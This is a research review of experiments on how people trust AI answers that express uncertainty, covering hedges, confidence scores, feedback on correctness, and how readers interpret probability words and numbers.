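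In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read responses in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence closely followed the stated confidence. It also rose with length, although the extra text did not help them judge whether the answer was correct. Readers of long explanations had an AUC of 0.54, and readers who saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" had 0.57, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect. A long explanation may therefore undo part of an assistant's opening hedge.

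### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The second experiment assigned the nine styles without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched it, Steyvers and colleagues filtered the ratings they already had. They set two thresholds, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and chose a style $s$ for each answer according to the model's confidence $p$:

$$s = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

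Then they kept only the ratings from people who had happened to see that style. For example, if $\theta_1$ is 0.4 and the model's confidence in an answer is 0.3, they would keep the ratings from people who read "I am not sure" and discard those from people who read "somewhat sure" or "sure" about the same answer.

In the remaining ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than it had with default explanations. Readers were still less well calibrated than the models.

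No participant used an assistant whose wording tracked its confidence. Over 40 questions with such an assistant, people might have learned that "not sure" was a useful warning and given it more weight. In the real experiment, they had reason to learn the opposite. The simulation shows that people understand the words when they see them, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat the assistant after a week. The researchers also tuned the thresholds on the data, though they report that the results depended little on the exact values.

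Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped users judge the AI's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell which answers to doubt but didn't know enough to replace them. The people who improved in the medical experiment could consult other sources.

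### Hedges on the wrong answers only

The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much it matters where an AI hedges. It used recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI, GPT-4.1 (2025), picks one from 24 and places it. The person knows the target pattern but cannot see the AI's board. In the experiment, 210 people in the UK took the describer's point of view and decided whether to accept each recorded move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

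| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message and description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Message, description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Message, description, and hedges when the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

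With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description of the piece helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew the right answers, added them to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People then judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

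Developers can't place hedges this way, because they would need to know in advance which answers are wrong. So the researchers also tried hedging whenever GPT-4.1's reported beliefs showed high uncertainty. Of these 42 hedges, 29 (69%) fell on wrong moves, compared with about 64% if hedges were placed at random. When a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as a sign that the move was safe.

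Each group had only about 42 people, and the differences between the self-hedged messages and the plain descriptions were not statistically significant. The harm from misplaced hedges is therefore less certain than the benefit of well-placed ones. People also judged recorded moves whose consequences did not affect them.

The hedges that models add without being asked seem to be a weak sign of which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

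### Results that point elsewhere

Other experiments have found that people like moderate hedging, or that showing uncertainty does not improve accuracy. In a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model whose suggestions expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the AI was accurate.

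The difference in tasks may explain why this result differs from the fall in willingness to use the medical assistant. Codenames players guess which words a clue refers to, and a medium hedge suits a suggestion that can be sensible without being certain. Someone who asks a yes-or-no medical question wants a fact, and may see "I'm not sure" as a failure to provide it. The wording may matter too, since "It could be", which Xu and colleagues give as an example of an uncertain phrase, describes the guess rather than the adviser. However, the benefit appeared regardless of accuracy, so it is not evidence of justified trust.

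In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a study more like the medical experiment. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words shaded in red. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

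Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or check the links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers conclude that detailed scores can lead people to rely on the scores instead of checking other sources. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" appeared to have the opposite effect.

Several differences in design could explain this. The verbal hedge came at the start of a reply and interrupted it, whereas the scores came with every answer and gave people something to study. The model also produced the scores, and it can be overconfident when it is wrong, so a wrong answer could look well checked. Finally, the experiment had about 48 people in each group, half as many as the earlier study, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

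*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested a standing disclaimer, shading of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when it was right.

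### When the AI never admits doubt

AI answers without a hedge also affect people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also see advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

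The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, and the hardest question was the only one that all three got wrong. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often current assistants give it. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
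|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With access to the AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when they had not asked for its advice. When no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it, and the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments that scored correctness. Besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI must have led some people away from answers they would have got right.

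When money was at stake, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer. In the third experiment, these stakes reduced requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of right answers among people with the AI from 11% to 16%. People with the AI still declined far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of the stakes on declining, but they found no sign of this; the stakes made people somewhat more cautious with or without the AI.

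These experiments varied whether people had access to advice, not how the advice was worded, so it remains unknown whether an AI that said "I'm not sure" would make its users more willing to say so themselves. The effect might also be weaker, or less worrying, when the advice is usually right, since people with a good source can sensibly answer more questions. But the experiments do suggest that leaving uncertainty out is not neutral, because a wrong answer stated without caveats can remove doubts that people would otherwise have had.

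In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found false health information more credible when the assistant giving it was more conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that 477 people each asked one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. In one case, the assistant said that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The report does not name the model behind the assistant.

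The researchers also tried three ways of prompting people to check the information: a small warning icon, a button they had to click before going on, and an optional button. Nearly half of those given the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the check. Because all the information was false, the experiment cannot show whether checking would also lower trust in true information.

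### Reactions in ordinary conversations

Laboratory participants know that someone is studying their answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined 489,283 exchanges in two collections of real chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these replies, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

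Users were generally more likely both to check an answer ("Are you sure?") and to challenge it ("That's wrong") when it expressed uncertainty. Uncertainty was also the only feature of the answers that shifted users towards checking rather than challenging, and the shift was small. It appeared in requests for technical help, where users can often ask a useful follow-up question about an uncertain answer.

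This fits the laboratory finding that hedges prompt some people to check, but it cannot show that the hedges caused the checking. Assistants may hedge more on hard questions, and users may question the answers to those anyway. The records also leave out anyone who checked with a search engine instead, and they do not show which answers were right. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is a weak check because the reply comes from the system that gave the first answer.

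## What happens to trust once people learn whether the answer was right?

Most of the experiments so far measured trust once, before participants knew whether the information was right. A rating taken at that point mainly shows how convincing the source sounded. A confident source may be rated highly at first but lose trust once people learn that its claim was false.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, showed this reversal with witnesses to a car accident. According to the magazine The Psychologist, people at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they did earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people treat confidence as a sign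 of accuracy only while they know nothing else about the source. Once people can see how well a witness's confidence matches the facts, they judge the witness by that instead.

People also consider whether the speaker had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger because the passenger has an identical twin. Another names the right passenger, but camera footage shows that the passenger's face was never visible. In their experiments, confident speakers who were wrong regained trust if their evidence had been strong, and those who were right lost trust if it had been weak.

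### A vaccine announcement that turns out to be wrong

The same reversal can happen to a government. In November 2020, before people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in the UK to imagine an official announcing a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that it was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would allow restrictions to end. The other half read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put effectiveness nearer 40%.

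Both groups trusted the official equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both once they read the new research, but it fell further among those who had read the certain version. They ended up trusting the official less than the other group did (*d* = 0.34). Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further, although the final difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

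The uncertain announcement was also wrong, because the true figure lay outside its range. It still protected trust, perhaps because 40% is closer to 50% than to 60%. But the announcements also differed in whether they explained the uncertainty and in how much they promised, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. Participants also only imagined the week between the announcement and the new research.

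The result bears on Osman and colleagues' case against openness, since admitting uncertainty in this experiment did no immediate harm and helped later. Earlier evidence is mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed intelligence forecasters less for missing an attack if the forecasts had expressed uncertainty, and another, on geological forecasts, that found no such benefit.

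### Showing people one answer, then the truth

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, applied the same before-and-after design to AI answers. They showed 5,151 American AI chatbot users a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

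Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw one of five indicators: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The researchers assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right. People rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated it again.

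The indicators had little effect even at first. The type of indicator accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. People who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 among those who saw a low-confidence signal. People were also poor at spotting errors, rating right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

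Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared and correctness mattered most (*d* = 1.94 for trust). If we randomly picked one person who had seen a right answer and one who had seen a wrong answer, the first would trust the chatbot more about 91% of the time, compared with 52% before the reveal.

The indicators may have had so little effect partly because people understood them differently. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight young AI users. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

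### Are cautious indicators safer?

Warren and colleagues report that trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence signal and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, counting right and wrong answers together. Trust dropped more when a confident answer proved wrong than when an unconfident one proved right. They suggest developers may do better to err on the side of caution.

The evidence that confidence affects trust differently when an answer is wrong than when it is right is weak. This interaction was statistically significant but explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how trust changed. Right answers raised trust by 0.45 points on average and wrong ones lowered it by 1.42, so comparing confident errors with unconfident successes mostly measures the effect of correctness.

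A larger fall in trust also doesn't necessarily mean that trust ended up lower. High-confidence answers started with slightly better ratings, so losing that initial advantage may explain some or all of the extra fall. The interviews had suggested a much stronger reaction. One participant, imagining a high-confidence answer that proved wrong, said "I would probably not use AI again." People may overestimate how strongly they would react, or one mistake in a screenshot may matter less to them than one they have acted on.

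Each person saw a single answer, so nobody could learn whether a low-confidence label was informative or the chatbot attached it to every answer. Participants also didn't have to act on the answer, so the experiment could not detect the main harm of excessive caution, which is that people reject correct answers or waste time checking them.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) did find harm of this kind in a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had confidence scores of 70% to 100%. For another, those five answers were all right but had scores of only 10% to 40%. A control group saw no misleading scores.

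Confident errors reduced bets much more than unconfident right answers did, but the two reduced earnings by similar amounts. Over the remaining 45 answers, when the scores were reliable again, the control group earned about 5.2 cents per answer, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 4.2 after the unconfident right answers. Excessive caution preserved more trust in the AI than overconfidence did but left users nearly as badly off, so it may protect the developer's reputation more than it helps users.

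### How slowly trust recovers

In the same game, bets averaged 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw confident errors. A single confident error had no clear effect, but after five, bets were still low at the end of the game. In a version that varied the number of errors, people who had seen five bet an average of 5.3 cents over the last 20 answers, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. By then they were almost as good at judging which answers were right (90% against 92%), but they still bet less on those judgments.

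The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI because people could also bet that an answer was wrong. A low bet may mean that someone no longer knows how to interpret the confidence scores. That reaction is sensible right after five misleading scores, but less so after 45 good ones.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied how people learn to correct for an AI that misstates its confidence. Over 50 rounds, 200 participants saw an AI's guess about which colour was most common among moving dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the guess was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

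| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores were harder to correct for, and 44% of the people shown them failed to learn the pattern.

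Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence $c_t$ in round $t$ into perceived confidence $v_t$:

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Here $b_t$ is baseline trust, and $w_t$ is how strongly the person responds to differences in stated confidence. After each answer, baseline trust changes in proportion to how surprising the result was:

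$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha\,(g_t - v_t)$$

The result $g_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The sensitivity $w_t$ changes in a similar way. For the overconfident AI, the estimated $\alpha$ was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. Suppose someone is 90% sure an answer is right. Then $b$ falls by 0.46 × 0.9, or 0.41, if the answer is wrong, but rises by only 0.29 × 0.1, or 0.03, if it is right. With $w$ held fixed, it takes about a dozen right answers to make up for one mistake, which may help explain the slow recovery in the betting game.

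Trust can also be easier to gain than to lose. With the underconfident AI, people's baseline trust changed more after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). At first they read a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%, and by the end as about 92%.

This experiment made learning unusually easy because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.99). The confidence of the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested did this far less well. A user of a real assistant would need many more examples to notice that its confidence was too high.

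### Track record against stated confidence

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared how a machine-learning model's stated confidence in each prediction and its overall accuracy affected people's trust. People could follow or ignore the model's predictions. Before they had seen how well it performed, its stated confidence explained about 11% of the variation in whether they believed its predictions were right, but almost none of the variation in how much they said they trusted it. Its stated accuracy had a modest effect on both, explaining about 2% and 4% of the variation, respectively. Stated and observed accuracy generally mattered more than confidence for people's willingness to follow the model and their reported trust, especially once they had watched it perform.

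Experience can mislead too, because each user sees only a small sample. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users' ratings of an AI corresponded most closely to its performance on the cases they had seen. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, about a third of users will see no errors in their first ten answers, while a quarter will see two or more. These groups could reach different views of the same system.

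People can also give the most recent answer too much weight. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust generally rose as people watched an accurate system work. But when they relied on it and would have done better without it, they trusted it less on the next task and performed worse. Accurate confidence scores may reduce such losses of trust. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025) describes earlier work in which performance mattered most for trust, but after a model's performance dropped, people trusted it more if it conveyed its confidence accurately than if it didn't.

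Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used an AI tool to estimate their earnings and could compare its estimates with their actual earnings. Different ways of presenting the uncertainty did not affect their trust and reliance uniformly. The drivers' perceptions of how accurate the estimates had been helped predict whether they planned to keep relying on the tool.

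### When people never learn the answer

In all these experiments with AI, people learned the right answer, usually within seconds. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't learn it. In the clearest of four experiments, 420 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then received AI advice on five of them. For some students the AI was right on all of the first four, and for the others it was wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been about 95% sure of. Some students talked with the AI, while others saw only a one-line message giving its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

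| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each round became much less willing to follow an AI that had been wrong. Without feedback, they followed it about as often as one that had been right (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance).

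Feedback also had a downside. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the AI get four answers right then let it talk them out of a correct answer. Its record gave them reason to trust it in general but no sign that this particular answer was wrong. An accurate statement of uncertainty could have warned them, but Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible and did not test hedges.

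People had some sense of how often an AI was wrong even without feedback. In an earlier experiment that gave none, they rated a consistently wrong AI as making more errors than one that had been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but about nine in ten still followed each AI on the last question, where they were unsure of the answer. Trust tended to be high from the start. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, people followed the AI on 83% of questions and human advisers on 65%, and they already followed the AI more often on the first question.

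Everyday use often resembles the condition without feedback. As Jones and colleagues point out, people tend to ask about things they don't know, so mistakes are hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides a chatbot's advice, and some historical and political questions are never settled.

Users can sometimes check an AI's answers, but they do so selectively. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. They mostly searched online or looked at the AI's sources, and one of the least common methods was asking the AI how confident it was. Nineteen percent said they had received no inaccurate answers in the past month. Some of them may have missed errors, since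 people who never check are unlikely to find any.

On questions that nobody checks, users believe an overconfident assistant more because it sounds sure, and they never discover its errors. They may judge it by its record on questions they can check. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that confident errors in either mathematics or trivia also reduced users' bets on the other subject, though by less. Judging an assistant this way works only if it is about equally reliable on the questions users can check and those they can't. An assistant that gets a user's arithmetic right may still be unreliable on the long-term effects of a diet.

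Developers or independent testers can partly make up for missing experience by publishing how often an assistant is right on a given type of question. Stated accuracy had an effect in Rechkemmer and Yin's study, which suggests that people would take some notice. But if a question has no settled answer, there is no accuracy figure to publish. An assistant can still show the evidence behind its confidence, and the witness experiments suggest that people care whether the two match. They would have to read the evidence, however, and one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted that they probably don't check sources when in a rush.

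## Should a probability be given in words, numbers or ranges?

Users can learn from experience how far to trust an assistant's confidence, but only if they know how confident it is. Words such as "likely" convey this poorly because people interpret them differently. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how American intelligence analysts found this out in March 1951, after warning that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A senior reader at the State Department asked Kent, one of the analysts, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65%, and the reader was surprised, having taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

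### What readers take the words to mean

Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. The table shows some of the figures that Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from the answers. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
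|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5% to 30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60% to 85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90% to 99% |

People agreed most about the meaning of phrases at the top of the scale and in its exact middle. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40% to 50% chance. Most participants were native English speakers and many were highly educated, so the wider public may disagree more.

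*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, a meta-analysis by Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), combined 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018. Average interpretations of 35 phrases ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the phrases, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain. The averages therefore put the phrases in a sensible order, but they don't predict well how a particular group of readers will interpret them. Vogel and colleagues also cite evidence that each person uses the words fairly consistently, so someone who reads "likely" as 60% today will probably do so next week, even if a colleague consistently reads it as 85%.

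How people interpret a phrase such as "a small chance" also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how language models express uncertainty, describes experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common. When the events were equally common, people gave higher figures for those with worse consequences. A patient who reads that a drug carries "a small chance" of nausea and "a small chance" of a stroke may therefore interpret the phrase as two different probabilities. It is hard to predict which will be higher, because nausea is more common but a stroke is more serious.

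Phrases that express nearly the same probability can also lead readers to opposite conclusions. In human ratings from earlier research, collected by Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, "possibly" averaged 38% and "not certain" 40%. Yet "it will possibly work" makes people think of reasons a treatment might succeed, while "it's not certain to work" makes them think of reasons it might fail. Psychologists call this directionality.

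Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) showed something similar with a lottery that had ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked to complete "it is possible to win", 80% of an audience wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 after "it is almost impossible to win". Both sentences are true, but only the first encourages people to buy a ticket. An assistant that switches between such phrases for variety may steer its users even when the probability hasn't changed. It can avoid this by giving both sides, as in "about a 40% chance that it works, and 60% that it doesn't".

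### Can a fixed vocabulary solve the problem?

After the Yugoslavia estimate, Kent and a colleague tried to define the words analysts used for probability. They began by attaching odds to 11 phrases, but decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence supported. So they started again from the numbers and kept five levels.

| Probability | Margin | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | about 6 points either way | Almost certain |
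| 75% | about 12 points | Probable |
| 50% | about 10 points | Chances about even |
| 30% | about 10 points | Probably not |
| 7% | about 5 points | Almost certainly not |

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts to stop adding words such as "serious" or "distinct" to it. He treated "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms for "probable".

Not all of these definitions matched ordinary usage. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what such phrases meant. 90% of the analysts put "probably" within ten percentage points of 75%, the most common answer. Only 55% agreed that closely on "believe" and 49% on "serious possibility". The policy officers, who had to act on the estimates, consistently gave lower figures than the analysts who wrote them.

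The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, prints its own scale for probability phrases in its reports. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the scale on 223 people from a university community. Each read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group had no guidance, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, either the panel's own range or a narrower one.

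| Phrase | The panel's definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence didn't include a range, people's estimates drifted towards the middle of the scale, and a quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. People also gave the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. Excluding "more likely than not", these limits fitted the panel's definitions 14% of the time with the table and 6% without it.

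Even when shown the range, half the readers took "very unlikely" to mean 17% or more. The test sentences may have contributed to this. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four of them to get enough examples of the negative phrases, which produced confusing wording such as "very unlikely that hot extremes [...] will not continue to become more frequent".

A later study across 24 countries found a similar result for "very likely", which most people read as around 70%, according to a summary by Fordham University. Putting numbers beside the words doubled the share of people who read the most extreme phrases as the panel intended.

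Readers also noticed how wide the range was. For "likely", people who saw a narrow range gave limits 19 points apart on average, compared with 32 points for people who saw the panel's wide range. But in the unemployment experiments described earlier, readers barely reacted to a wider range. A percentage is limited to between 0 and 100, which may make it easier to recognize a wide range.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based a scale on how people already use probability words and found that it communicated more effectively than the panel's. An assistant's developer could do the same, but no scale will make all readers interpret the words the same way. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, add that readers often ignore definitions printed separately from the text, so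 a help page explaining what an assistant means by "likely" would probably have little effect.

### What does a language model mean by "likely"?

Language models learn probability words from human writing, so they might use them much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this by asking 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 phrases. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

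The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but generally gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a model's probability is 51% and it writes "possible", a typical reader will assume a lower probability. For the same reason, "side effects are unlikely" will sound safer than the model's estimate. But the size of the gap depends on which human ratings are used. In the ratings Duan and colleagues collected, people put "possible" at 46%, which would remove most of the difference.

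Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models convert consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's was off by 15. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, so they would have done better by always answering 50.

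Duan and colleagues found a much larger gap because they measured something else. They had seven models answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge, and told them to include phrases from a list in their answers. An algorithm then gave each phrase a score $c$ that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. For each answer, it tried to minimise

$$-z\log \bar c-(1-z)\log(1-\bar c)$$

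where $\bar c$ is the average score of the phrases in the answer, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a phrase appears alone in ten answers and seven of them are right, this total is lowest at $c = 0.7$. The table compares people's readings with the scores for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on science exam questions.

| Phrase | People's reading | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
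| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that models and people attach different probabilities to the same words. The scores are weak evidence for that, because they reflect how often GPT-4o was right when it used a phrase, not how it would define the phrase. A model can define "very likely" as 90% and still use it for answers that are mostly wrong.

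Some of the scores also look unstable. The score of exactly zero for "likely" may reflect a handful of wrong answers. The highest score is exactly 1, so the researchers may have stretched the scores to fill the scale, in which case 0.36 is not a probability. The algorithm moves the scores of phrases that share short runs of text closer together. If those are runs of letters, this would link "likely" with "unlikely", although the adjustment has only a small weight.

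A more reliable result comes from using people's readings of the wording directly as confidence scores. In seven of eight tests, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But on school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's wording had an AUC of 0.41, which is worse than chance, so a reader who relied more on its surer-sounding answers would have done worse than one who ignored the wording.

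A model can convey the wrong probability even if it and its reader agree on what words like "likely" mean. Using numbers removes any disagreement over meaning, but a model can also write "85%" beside answers that are right half the time.

### The case for and against numbers

The strongest argument for numbers is that anyone can check their calibration later. Nobody can check "possible" this way, because it fits any outcome. Kent similarly complained about colleagues who liked phrases such as "may well" because they suggested odds without committing the writer to any. He called these colleagues "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians", but admitted that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expressed it.

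Words can also be an honest choice, because, as Budescu and colleagues note, a vague term can reflect real disagreement among experts that a single figure hides. A figure such as 73% can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The researchers advise matching the precision of the message to that of the evidence. Rounding helps, and readers probably lose little by it, since in Kucharski's quiz more than half the answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five.

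Readers also misunderstand numbers. YouGov's *How likely is likely?* recalls that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump slightly more than a one in four chance of winning the 2016 election. When Trump won, many people took this as proof the model was wrong. FiveThirtyEight later tried saying how often a candidate won in 100 simulations, which makes it easier to see that the candidate sometimes loses. It can also be unclear what a percentage is a percentage of. In the interviews described earlier, "85% confident" was interpreted in conflicting ways.

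For most written answers, the evidence favours a familiar word with a rounded number beside it. The number narrows the meaning of the word, and the word helps people who skip numbers. Experts should not assume that lay readers skip numbers. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which doctors preferred to give probabilities in words, while patients preferred to receive them as numbers.

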